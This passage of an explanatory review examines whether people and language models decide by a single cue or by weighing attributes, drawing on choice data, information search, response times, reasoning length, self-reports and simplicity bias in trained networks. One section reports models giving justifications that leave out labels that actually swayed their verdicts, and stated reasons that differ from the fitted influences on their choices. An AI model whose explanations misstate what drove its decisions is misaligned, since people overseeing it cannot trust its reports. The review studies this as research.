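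A cell that stays closed is strong evidence that its value didn't affect the choice, because the chooser never saw it. An open cell shows only that the chooser could have used the value. Someone might open all eight cells out of thoroughness and still decide based on cue 1 alone.

Early stopping doesn't quite prove a shortcut either. If each cue outweighs all the later ones combined, a weigher can also safely stop at the first cue on which the options differ. The tester could distinguish this weigher from a lexicographic chooser by using graded attributes and announcing that the later ones may now take more extreme values. The weigher would then have to open more cells, but the lexicographic chooser would not.

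Information boards can change how people decide. Glöckner argues that Mouselab and similar tools discourage automatic weighing because they make people read values one by one, which prevents quick comparisons and overall impressions. The effort of each click may also encourage take-the-best, as paying for information does. Eye tracking interferes less because all the values stay in view.

A language model that has all the information in its prompt has nothing to look up, so the tester has to hold some back and make it available on request. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) did this with models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each of four scenarios, something was at risk, such as the lives of 600 people in an outbreak. The safe option saved a third for certain, and the risky one saved all or none. The wording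 described the outcomes either as gains or as losses. Before choosing, a model could open cards from a set of seven, with names such as "Cost", "Reliability" and "Worst case". Each card had one line about each option, and the limit was zero, two, three or four cards.

The experiment tested whether reading more cards makes models less sensitive to wording. Without cards, the share of safe choices was 27 to 79 percentage points lower under loss wording than under gain wording. The gap was smaller in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit that allowed cards, but it was reliably under 10 points in only two. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points with no cards to 4 points with four cards. GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from 60 points to 36 with two cards, then rose to 66 with four. Some of the reductions may have other causes, because the prompt had a different format when cards were available and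 most of the cards' content counted against the risky option.

The study can't show whether the models used a shortcut, because they had to name all their cards before reading any and so couldn't stop once one card had decided the choice. They also nearly always took as many cards as the limit allowed. The study does illustrate the difference between looking at information and using it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini both favoured the worst-case and reliability cards, yet with four cards open their gaps were 4 and 66 points respectively.

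A comparison group of 198 students saw each card before deciding whether to open another. They opened at most one card in 41% of decisions and all four in 44%. A test for shortcuts should let models do the same and put each option's value in a separate cell. Even then, a model might stop early because it undervalues information. *S1CogBench* (2026) suggests this as one possible explanation for how models built to make quick decisions behaved in a Mouselab task.

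When a question has several correct answers, the one a model gives can hint at its search order. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) compared two searches on puzzles in which five entities each had to take a different one of five values. One search fills in the entities in name order, and the other starts with the entity that has the fewest possible values. On new puzzles for which the two searches predicted different solutions, three models' answers matched the fewest-values search 42% to 48% of the time and name order 11% to 16% of the time. Hou and Tang present the search as a description of the answers, not of the computation inside the model. The entity with the fewest possible values is also the one that appears most often in the puzzle's constraints, so a model that simply starts with the most-mentioned entity would give the same answers.

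### Response time and confidence

Take-the-best takes more steps when the deciding cue comes later. If cue 1 settles the choice, the chooser reads two values and makes one comparison. If cues 1 and 2 tie and cue 3 decides, the chooser reads six values and makes three comparisons, so the answer should take longer. A weighted sum takes the same number of steps every time. Someone using take-the-best should also be more confident when the deciding cue is more valid, whatever the later cues show, while someone using a weighted sum should be more confident when the totals are further apart.

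Glöckner's multiple-measure maximum-likelihood method adds both measures to the classification of choices. For each question *i*, a rule *k* predicts a relative time *t<sub>i</sub>*, scaled so that the predictions for the different item types add up to 0 and span a range of 1. The method assumes that the logarithm of the response time, *x<sub>i</sub>*, varies normally around *μ* + *t<sub>i</sub>R*:

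$$L_k=L_k(\text{choices})\times\prod_i\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{\left[x_i-(\mu+t_iR)\right]^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\times L_k(\text{confidence})$$

The first factor is the likelihood from the choice-only method. The last factor has the same form as the time factor, with its own mean, spread and scale. The tester estimates *R*, the gap in log time between the slowest and fastest item types, from the data. In Glöckner's set of six item types, cue 1 decides five and a later cue decides the sixth, so take-the-best's predictions are −.167 for the five and .833 for the sixth. If *R* is .3, the sixth type takes *e*<sup>.3</sup>, or about 1.35, times as long as the others. The weighted additive rule predicts no time differences between item types, so it doesn't need *R*.

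Suppose a take-the-best user answers ten questions of each type, and take-the-best and the weighted additive rule predict every choice equally well. If the gap in log time is one standard deviation, take-the-best lowers −2 ln *L* for the response times by 60 ln(1 + 5/36), or about 7.8. BIC adds a penalty of about 2.9 for take-the-best's extra parameter (ln 18, for six item types and three measures), so take-the-best has the lower BIC. If the gap is only half a standard deviation, the improvement shrinks to about 2.0, and the weighted additive rule has the lower BIC although the chooser never used it.

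Glöckner's simulations show the same bias towards rules that predict no differences in response time when the real differences are small. He recommends using item types with large expected time differences and asking more questions of each type. Overall, the extra measures improve classification. When 25% of choices were errors, they raised the share of correct classifications from 93% to 96% for take-the-best, from 79% to 94% for the equal-weight rule and from 61% to 83% for guessing.

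Response times are harder to interpret when the options are close. People usually answer faster when one option is clearly better, and when the top cue ties, the weighted totals are often close too. A slow answer may then come from someone who weighs all the cues and finds the choice hard, rather than someone who checks the cues in order. The tester can separate these explanations with items on which the deciding cue comes late but the totals are further apart. The items below use weights of .30, .20, .10 and .05, and both rules choose A on every item.

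| Cues favouring A | Cues favouring B | A's weighted lead | Take-the-best user | Weigher who is slower on close calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | .55 | Fast | Fastest |
| 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 | .15 | Equally fast | Slowest |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | .25 | Slower | In between |

Pachur (2022), in *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*, used response times to check a classification of people's decision rules. In his first experiment, 80 people picked the more valuable of two diamonds, described by four or eight attributes that were all in view. He classified each person by their choices and by whether their answers slowed down when the deciding attribute came later. The classification didn't use the difference in speed between the four-attribute and eight-attribute groups, so that difference was a separate test. The take-the-best users were about as fast with eight attributes as with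 four, as expected if they ignored most of the attributes, though only five people in the four-attribute groups used the rule. The compensatory choosers took more than three times as long with eight attributes as with four. With four, they were about as fast as the take-the-best users, so a quick answer doesn't by itself show that someone used a shortcut.

Pachur also cites several studies in which people's choices fitted take-the-best, but their response times and confidence seemed to depend on attributes that come after the one that decided the choice. They had apparently taken in information that take-the-best ignores, even though it did not change their choices.

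### The length of a model's reasoning

A language model that answers immediately does about the same amount of computation whichever rule it follows, so its response time is of little use for identifying the rule. Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer, and the length of that text might serve as a substitute for response time.

In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, Davidson (2025) tested something close to take-the-best's prediction. He asked 1,854 people and six reasoning models which of two invented social media posts was more likely to violate a hate-speech policy. The posts varied in the slur they used, if any, and in their topic, author, replies and likes. When both posts contained the same slur, so the strongest cue could not decide between them, people took 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more. The topic appeared in 95% of the summaries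 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in these cases, compared with 78% when the slurs differed, and replies and likes also appeared more often.

These results fit take-the-best, but they also fit a weigher who finds close calls harder. Other details count against a strict lexicographic rule. Grok 4 wrote over ten times as much when comparing a homophobic post with a racist one as when comparing a racist post with one that had no slur, although the slurs differed both times and that difference should have ended the search. Gemini also often mentioned the topic when the slurs differed, which is hard to explain if it stopped at the slur. For five of the six models, the lengths did not form a single cluster, which is what one might expect if a model either stops early or reads on. But Davidson points out that a single process applied to easy and hard pairs could produce the same pattern.

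Reasoning length is also a noisy measure. In Davidson's data, it correlated with human response times at only .15 to .19 for single decisions, but at .85 to .93 for averages over each combination of slurs. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found correlations of .16 to .30 across a set of puzzles. Question length can inflate these correlations. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), question length alone correlated with human times at .67, though the models' reasoning was still linked to human times after controlling for it.

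The length of a model's reasoning also depends on factors unrelated to its decision rule. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that reasoning length could track difficulty for mazes that resembled the training data, but not for less familiar ones. In *Beyond the Opening* (2026), replacing only the first token (a word or part of one) of existing reasoning substantially changed how much more the model wrote, even when the text just after that token stayed the same.

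Reasoning length can therefore help identify a model's rule, but it is weaker evidence than response time is for people. The tester should compare a model only with itself, on questions of the same format and length, and average over many runs. The test also needs to separate items where the deciding cue comes late from items where the options are nearly equal, which Davidson's did not.

### What people and models say about their reasons

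People can often say how much each attribute mattered to them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between rental homes or between films, each described by nine attributes. The participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and which of several simplifying methods, if any, they had used. The researchers compared these reports with the weights and method that best fitted each person's choices.

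The correlation between reported and fitted weights averaged .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 in the study of films. Only 35%, 36% and 47% of people correctly named their method, though this was better than the 17% expected from guessing. Many people had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still .75, .82 and .52 when those people were excluded. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to forecast the results. They expected a correlation of only .44 for homes, but their average forecast for the share of people who would correctly name their method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

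People might have worked out their weights by remembering what they chose. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observers for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' own, by .17 for homes and .25 for films, so people seem to know something about their decisions that observers couldn't infer from the choices. Participants had been told in advance to pay attention to how they chose, which may have made their reports more accurate than usual.

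Testers most need self-reports when the choices fit more than one rule, which is also when the reports are hardest to check. Morris and colleagues judged the accuracy of self-reports by comparing them with rules fitted to the choices. When a weighted sum with steeply decreasing weights and a lexicographic rule fit equally well, that comparison can't show which report is accurate.

There is good evidence that recognising a cue and acting on it are separate in language models. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. Each model had to say which source had the better record and, in a separate request, choose which claim to support. The researchers then swapped the two records, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much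 the choices changed. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Correctly named the better source | Shift in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

A model's ability to name the better source barely predicts whether the source's record will affect its choice. For example, Qwen3.5-27B named the better source 99% of the time, but swapping the sources' records moved its choices by less than 1 point, while changing the order of the text moved them by 44 points.

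A large shift doesn't prove a shortcut, because the sources were otherwise evenly matched and a decision-maker that weighed all the evidence would also switch. A cue's influence also depends on the prompt. In a further experiment, repeating the relevant facts in the prompt raised the effect of the swap on Qwen3.5-27B from 1 point to 26. Organising the facts into a record and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64.

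Models can also leave out an influence when they explain a decision. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick the better of two texts and briefly say why. They used 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and added labels with an invented date or type of author. GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% when the labels were swapped. Swapping the dates shifted Gemini's choices by 16 points. When one answer was labelled as an expert's and the other's source as unknown, swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points.

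None of the justifications mentioned the labels; they cited qualities such as clarity and completeness. Most verdicts probably didn't depend on the label, so most justifications had no reason to mention it, but the justifications for verdicts that did depend on it also left it out. The prompt asked only why the chosen text was better and listed the verdict before the reason, so a model following that order gave its verdict before writing its explanation. A prompt asking what influenced the verdict might have produced more mentions.

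### When the evidence conflicts

Suppose the drug model's stated reason is that it balanced safety against success rates, but it recommends the safer drug however high the other drug's success rate rises. The tester should trust the recommendations over the stated reason, because changing one attribute while holding the rest fixed shows what influences the choice within the range tested. Likewise, if the stated reason is that only safety mattered, but the recommendation switches when the success rate rises, the stated reason is wrong.

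Search records deserve as much trust as choices when they show that a piece of information was never opened, but less when they show that it was. If the model asks for the success rates every time but they never change its recommendation, the tester has no evidence that it weighs them. Response times and confidence are the next most trustworthy evidence. They can't overturn a clear pattern of choices, but they can help to decide between rules that predict the same choices, if the test separates cases where the deciding cue comes late from cases where the options are nearly equal. Reasoning length deserves less trust than either.

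People's reports of how heavily they weigh each attribute deserve some trust, especially if they knew in advance that they would have to give them. A language model's stated reasons rank last among these kinds of evidence and are most useful for suggesting which attributes to test.

Weaker evidence can still show that the choice test was too narrow. If the drug model's reasoning gets longer as the other drug's success rate rises, but its recommendation stays the same, the tester should try a smaller safety gap or a larger benefit before concluding that nothing can outweigh safety.

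## Why trained networks sometimes rely on a single cue

A neural network learns its decision rule through training, which adjusts the network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors on examples. It can learn to rely on a single cue because the training tasks reward doing so. This can also happen when several cues predict the answer equally well, because the network may learn the easiest one and neglect the rest.

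### Tasks that reward a single cue

In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on many small choice tasks to see whether they would learn simple rules without being programmed to. Each task had ten choices between two options with four graded attributes. For each task, they drew new attribute weights at random, some positive and some negative. After each choice, the network received the correct answer and updated its estimate of the weights. Its parameters stayed fixed after training, but it could still adapt to a new task by keeping a running memory of that task's answers.

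The tasks had three versions. In the first, the attributes came in order of importance, but high values could be good or bad. In the second, high values were always good, but the order of importance was unknown. The third gave neither kind of information.

Some networks were trained only to minimise errors. Others were also penalised for complexity, measured by the number of bits needed to describe their parameters. Penalised networks put almost all the weight on the top attribute when given the ranking, and weighted all four attributes nearly equally when given the directions. When given neither, they combined several attributes with different weights. Networks without the penalty tended towards the simple rules early in a task but traded attributes off more as they received feedback. Single-cue decisions therefore depended on both the ranking and the complexity penalty.

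The other three attributes were useful too. Ignoring signs, weights drawn this way have a largest value of about 1.5 on average, and the other three add up to about 1.7. The network probably came to use the one-cue rule because it only had to learn whether high values of the top attribute are good or bad.

People behaved similarly. A one-cue rule best described the choices of 23 of the 28 students who knew the ranking, and an equal-weight rule best described the choices of all 24 students who knew the directions. This is unusual, because most people seem to weigh the cues when information is free and in plain view. But these students had to learn the weights from ten answers per task, which may have made a simple rule more attractive.

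### Tasks written by a language model

Binz and colleagues designed their tasks by hand. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) instead used tasks that the language model Claude 2 wrote, which were meant to resemble everyday problems. Claude 2 first named some attributes and a quantity to predict from them, then filled in the numbers. The researchers generated about 7,000 tasks for each of the three versions and trained a network on each set, without a complexity penalty. They call the resulting models ERMI (ecologically rational meta-learned inference).

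To compare the models' weights, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

$$G=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|w_i-w_j|}{2d\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *d* is the number of attributes and the *w<sub>i</sub>* are the sizes of their weights. The coefficient is 0 when the weights are equal and 1 − 1/*d* when one attribute has all the weight, which is .75 for four attributes. On Binz and colleagues' tasks, ERMI's coefficient averaged .34 with a known ranking, .07 with known directions and .18 with neither.

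Jagadish and colleagues interpret the coefficient of .34 as a one-reason strategy. The order of the three numbers fits the idea that the training environment shapes the rule, but .34 is less than half the maximum. Weights drawn at random as Binz and colleagues drew theirs have an average coefficient of a little over .3, so a model that learned all four true weights perfectly would score about the same. ERMI also had no limit on complexity, and in the earlier study, networks without such a limit often traded attributes off.

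Even a higher coefficient would not show that the rule is non-compensatory. The table shows what different weights imply when cues are yes/no and cue 1 favours one option while the other three cues favour the alternative.

| Weights | Gini coefficient | Result for the option with cue 1 |
|---|---|---|
| .25, .25, .25, .25 | 0 | Loses |
| .44, .36, .14, .06 | .34 | Loses |
| .51, .26, .13, .10 | .34 | Wins |
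| .50, .50, 0, 0 | .50 | Ties |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | .75 | Wins |

The coefficient measures how unequal the weights are overall, not whether they fall steeply enough to rule out trade-offs, so two sets of weights with the same coefficient can give opposite choices. When attributes are finely graded, as in these experiments, even weights that fall very steeply allow some trade-offs.

### Training that settles on the easiest cue

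A network can also come to rely on one cue when the tasks don't favour it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed this with artificial data in which any one of 50 cues was enough to tell two classes apart perfectly. For one cue, low values meant one class and high values the other. The other 49 were harder to learn because the classes alternated in five bands along each scale.

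The researchers tested which cues a trained network used by shuffling some cues' values among the examples, which broke the link between those cues and the class. The network could only guess after they shuffled the easy cue, but shuffling all 49 harder cues had no effect. They shuffled those 49 as a block, so all of them pointed to the wrong class in about half of the examples, and the network still followed the easy cue. Yet networks trained without the easy cue learned the harder ones and classified every example correctly.

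The same thing happened with images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In another experiment, the easy cue was uninformative in 10% of examples, while each harder cue still predicted the class perfectly. The networks learned to use only the easy cue. They scored about 95% on new examples, which is what a chooser gets by following the easy cue and guessing when it is uninformative. A lexicographic chooser would have moved on to the next cue in those cases and scored 100%.

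One proposed explanation is gradient starvation. Gradient training changes a network in response to its remaining errors, so once the network has removed most of them by learning an easy cue, few errors remain to make it learn harder cues. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes a related theoretical result, in which a network's response to one cue shrinks as another cue gets stronger. The paper also reports a similar preference in texture images, where networks relied on a few coarse patterns although many fine ones together predicted the answer better.

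### When the easiest cue loses

Shah and colleagues used data built to make the effect visible. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because it is hard to say what counts as a single cue in ordinary data. They gave a rigorous definition and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer, the simplest kind that can learn curved boundaries between classes.

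Gradient training may not be the only reason networks prefer an easy cue. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, cite work showing that even untrained networks tend to compute simple functions, and that this tendency depends heavily on the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input. They developed a method for learning new activation functions, and different ones steered networks towards different cues in the same images, so the preference for an easy cue depends partly on the network's design.

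The amount of training data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training answers in as few bits as possible. A rule costs *L* bits to describe, plus *c* bits per example for whatever it fails to predict. A complex rule becomes the cheaper one when the number of examples exceeds

$$N^{*}=\frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{simple}}}{c_{\text{simple}}-c_{\text{complex}}}$$

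If the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.2 bits per example, the switch happens at 5,000 examples. If both rules predict perfectly, the complex one saves nothing and the switch never happens, which fits Shah and colleagues' first experiment. For their unreliable easy cue, the formula predicts a switch to the harder cues if the training set is large enough.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to classify coloured handwritten digits as high or low. Colour was an easy but unreliable cue, and with more training data the networks switched from relying on colour to relying on the digit's shape. In a second set-up, the images also contained small watermarks that predicted the answer well but took many examples to memorise. With enough data, the networks switched from shape to the watermarks. Across versions of the task, the predicted and observed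 switch points correlated at .976.

The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks changed gradually and used both cues for a while. A network tested during this period may trade off the two cues, although the same design trained on much less or much more data would rely mainly on one.

Changing the training method can also help. Using the images with a digit above a photograph, Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found a method that made networks pick up more information from the photograph. It is less clear that such methods work for larger systems. In language models, several methods meant to make a group of networks learn different things did no better on unfamiliar text than training the networks independently.

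### Shape against texture

Nobody can list in advance every cue in ordinary photographs, so researchers have set a few broad ones against each other. In a 2018 experiment, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used software to give an object in one picture the texture of another; for example, they gave an airplane the texture of a clock. People mostly classified the images by shape, while convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers, mostly classified them by texture. Many researchers concluded that such networks are biased towards texture.

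Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The added textures also carried colours and pieces of the second object's outline. They covered the background as well as the object, so the texture class took up more of the picture. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

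Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary pictures and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, then used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt the shapes of parts as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, and CLIP is a model trained on pictures with their captions.

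| | Overall shape disrupted | Shapes of parts disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but only 28% when the shapes of parts were removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance.

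The changes to shape and texture were not equally strong, which weakens the comparison between them. By the researchers' measures, the finer shuffling left about 18% of the shape information, while a nearly identical setting of the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. Part of the gap between 28% and 80% may come from this difference. Shuffling also creates artificial edges that could confuse a network. Comparisons down a column are safer because every row had the same pictures and changes. They clearly show that the basic ResNet50 depends more on intact local shapes than people do.

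A further experiment suggests that texture is less important for ordinary photographs than it had seemed. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed two cues at once, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour. Suppressing two cues is informative because weakening just one may do little harm if another can replace it.

The cue a network relies on most also depends on its training data. Reducing texture lowered accuracy much more in ResNet50 networks trained on satellite and aerial images than in those trained on ordinary photographs. A field or a residential area has a typical texture but no fixed outline, so texture helps a network classify it. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour.

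### Winning a conflict and being used

A network that answers "clock" for every picture with an airplane's shape and a clock's texture may favour texture only slightly over shape. If texture adds 1.1 points to the clock's score and shape adds 1.0 to the airplane's, the network will always answer "clock", although it uses both cues almost equally. The table compares this network with two others that would give the same answers.

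| Network | Shape and texture conflict | Texture removed | Shape made clearer during the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up both cues, with slightly more weight on texture | Texture | Goes by shape | Switches to shape |
| Lexicographic, with texture first | Texture | Goes by shape | Stays with texture |
| Learned only texture | Texture | Guesses | Stays with texture |

Removing a cue shows whether the network can use other cues, but it can't distinguish the first network from the second. To tell them apart, the tester has to keep the texture fixed and strengthen the shape in steps, as with the rising success rates in the drug example.

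## Experiments on how language models weigh attributes

Researchers have recently had language models make many thousands of choices between drugs, headphones, hotel rooms and pieces of writing. Most of these studies summarise the choices with a weighted sum, usually a logit choice model. A sum with steep enough weights makes the same choices as a lexicographic rule, so evidence about shortcuts comes from details such as how steep the fitted weights are and whether a larger lead on one attribute ever outweighs a lead on another.

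### Drugs, policies and software

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, four models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B) each made choices in two settings, one with little or no reasoning and one with more. Every question described two drugs, policies or software products by four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to pick the drug that would do most for patients over five years. The researchers kept only pairs in which each option was better on at least one attribute.

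Each combination of language model, setting and theme had its own logit model, fitted to 400 problems and tested on 100 new ones. The logit models, which gave each attribute its own weight, predicted 80.4% of the new choices. Adding up the levels with equal weights predicted 69.2%, and counting the attributes on which each option leads predicted 63.4%, so the language models were evidently not tallying.

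The appendix compares two more flexible formulas. One gives one-step and two-step leads separate weights, and it predicted 80.5% of choices. The other looks up how the model chose in training problems with the same four leads, relying on the additive prediction where it has little data, and it predicted 80.6%. None of the five candidate formulas is lexicographic. The lookup formula could in principle have picked up a rule that a sum misses, but it had little data per combination of leads, with only 400 training problems for about 230 possible combinations.

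When Qwen3-14B chose between policies without reasoning, effectiveness had 40% of the total fitted weight, compliance 22%, safety 22% and ease of implementation 16%. When Ministral-3-14B chose software, the shares were 38%, 28%, 20% and 14%. With three levels per attribute, a weighted sum rules out trade-offs only if each weight is more than twice the sum of all later weights. If a chooser followed one fixed order but made random errors, its first fitted weight would be roughly three or more times the second. Here the ratios are 1.8 and 1.4, so a fixed lexicographic order describes both models poorly.

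It is harder to rule out that a model considers attributes in an order that changes from choice to choice. A model that picks its first attribute at random, as in elimination by aspects, also gets fairly equal weights. So does a model that favours whichever attribute the prompt lists first, because each attribute came first in some prompts and the researchers fitted all the prompts together.

The researchers also asked each model to name the attribute that mattered most. The answer matched the attribute with the largest contribution to the fitted sum 61% of the time. Part of the mismatch comes from cases where the two largest contributions were close. In the quarter of cases where they were closest, the model named a different attribute 42% of the time, compared with 11% where they were furthest apart. For 314 of the mismatches, the researchers then deleted one attribute at a time. Deleting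 the attribute with the largest contribution changed the choice in 59% of cases, and deleting the one the model had named changed it in 36%.

A statistical fit to a language model's choices is a better guide to what influences them than the model's own account. But if removing one attribute changes the choice, that doesn't show that the model used only that attribute, since a model that adds up several attributes will often change its choice too when the largest term is removed.

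Another experiment nearly distinguished between the rules. The options were plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks, each with six attributes, and the researchers set one attribute at a time to medium for both plans. Under a fixed lexicographic order, the last attribute almost never decides the choice, so equalising it should change very few choices. Equalising the least influential attribute changed 9% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 11% of Qwen3-14B's. But across repeats and changes of layout, two answers to the same problem differed 18% of the time for GPT-5-mini and 14% for Qwen3-14B, so these changes may be noise.

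### Shopping agents

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models shop in a simulated online store, in over 80,000 trials. Each agent had two product pages open and was told to put the best product in the cart. The products came from the same category, with customer ratings at most 10 points apart on a 100-point scale and prices at most 50% apart. Many pages carried an added nudge, such as a line calling the product a best seller.

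Most models strongly preferred the higher-rated product and, less strongly, the cheaper one. In a second set of pairs, where both products had the same rating, price affected many models' choices far more. For OpenAI's o3, being cheaper raised a product's chance of being chosen by 15 percentage points when ratings differed and by 83 when they were equal. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents use hierarchical rules, choosing by rating first and by price when ratings tie.

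An ordinary weighted sum predicts much of the same pattern. Let *r* be the log-odds that a better rating adds and *p* the log-odds that a lower price adds, and let *σ* turn log-odds into a probability. If the cheaper product is also the better rated one in half of the pairs, then

$$\text{price effect}=\sigma(r+p)-\sigma(r-p),\qquad \text{rating effect}=\sigma(r+p)+\sigma(r-p)-1$$

When ratings were equal, o3's price effect was 83 points, which means it chose the cheaper product about 92% of the time, so *p* is 2.4. An *r* of 3.65 then gives the observed rating effect of 78 points. With these values, the sum predicts that the price effect falls to 22 points when ratings differ. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for three other models.

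| Model | Rating effect | Price effect, equal ratings | Price effect, different ratings | Same, predicted by a sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.6 | 83.3 | 15.2 | 22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 93.2 | 30.2 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 75.5 | 24.5 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 75.1 | 33.8 | 47 |

The effect of price can shrink even when the weights are not very unequal. For o3, a rating lead counts about 1.5 times as much as a price lead. The price effect shrinks mainly because probabilities can't go above 100%. When the better-rated product is also cheaper, the model is already almost certain to choose it, so a lower price can barely raise that probability.

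The sum overshoots in all four cases, by 5 to 14 points. A nudge moved o3's choices by 48 points when ratings and prices were both equal, by 19 when only ratings were equal, and by 8 when both differed. The same method predicts 18 points for each of the last two cases, which is close to the observed 19 but far above the observed 8. Ratings may therefore dominate somewhat more than a simple sum allows. But the pairs with equal ratings were different products, and the calculation treats every lead as the same size, so these overshoots are weak evidence for a hierarchy.

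Under a strict hierarchy with ratings first, price could not affect choices when ratings differed, but 13 of the 17 models significantly favoured the cheaper product in those pairs. A hierarchy with a threshold could explain this, because it would treat small rating differences as ties and decide them by price. If o3 treated the ratings as tied in 18% of the pairs, its price effect would be about 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro would need a wider threshold, one that produced ties in 45% of the same pairs.

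The hierarchy doesn't hold for every model either. When ratings were equal, Claude Sonnet 4's price effect fell from 33 points to 20, while its preference for the product it had viewed second grew from a statistically insignificant 9 points to 38. GPT-4.1 Mini showed no significant response to price in either set.

Cherep and colleagues also varied the size of the differences. Once a product was clearly cheaper, lowering its price further had little effect, and they infer that the direction of a difference matters more to agents than its size. However, when prices in these pairs varied widely, ratings were about the same, and vice versa. An agent that weighs price against ratings will also choose the cheaper product nearly every time if the ratings are about equal, whether it saves 20% or 50%. Testing the inference would require pairs in which the saving on one product grows while the other's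 lead in ratings stays fixed.

Describing the user in the prompt greatly changed how the agent weighed attributes. When the user was on a tight budget, price dominated and the other attributes lost most of their influence. Cherep and colleagues compare this to a switch, but an instruction that multiplied one attribute's weight several times would produce the same pattern. When they searched the agents' written reasoning, the hierarchy of attributes was hard to see.

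They also gave the original pairs to 30 people, whose choices shifted by only 5 points for ratings and 9 for price. Individual people may still have responded strongly, because these figures average over 30 people who may have wanted different things from the same headphones. Each model's figures come from a single chooser tested 1,500 times.

### Price against quality

A strict one-attribute rule is easier to test when the attributes conflict in every question. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) built a benchmark of about 140,000 such questions and ran it on 12 models. The benchmark covers 100 products, from chef's knives to fishing reels, and each question offers a standard version and a premium version that is better and more expensive. A model that chose only by price would always take the standard version, and one that chose only by quality would always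 take the premium version. Neither would change its choice if the premium version's price rose further or its description improved.

Doubling the ratio between the two prices lowered the share of premium choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling the ratio between the two quality scores (which GPT 5.4 had assigned from the descriptions) raised it by 44. Both effects were in the expected direction for all ten models in this part of the analysis, which excluded GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash because their token scores were unavailable.

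This is better evidence of weighing than the shopping results. It is also hard to explain with a lexicographic semiorder, which does not easily produce a clear response to both the price gap and the quality gap. A semiorder that starts with price responds to the size of the price gap, because the gap can cross the threshold. But when it moves on to quality, it picks the premium version whatever the size of the quality gap, unless that gap is so small that the model has to guess. A semiorder that starts with quality responds to the quality gap but largely ignores how much more the premium version costs.

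However, these figures are averages over many products, and a model might choose dish soap by price and watercolour paints by quality. Sun and colleagues varied prices with the descriptions fixed, and descriptions with the prices fixed. Their averages don't show whether the highest price a model will accept for the premium version of a given product rises with that version's quality advantage, a pattern that would distinguish a trade-off from a mixture of cutoffs.

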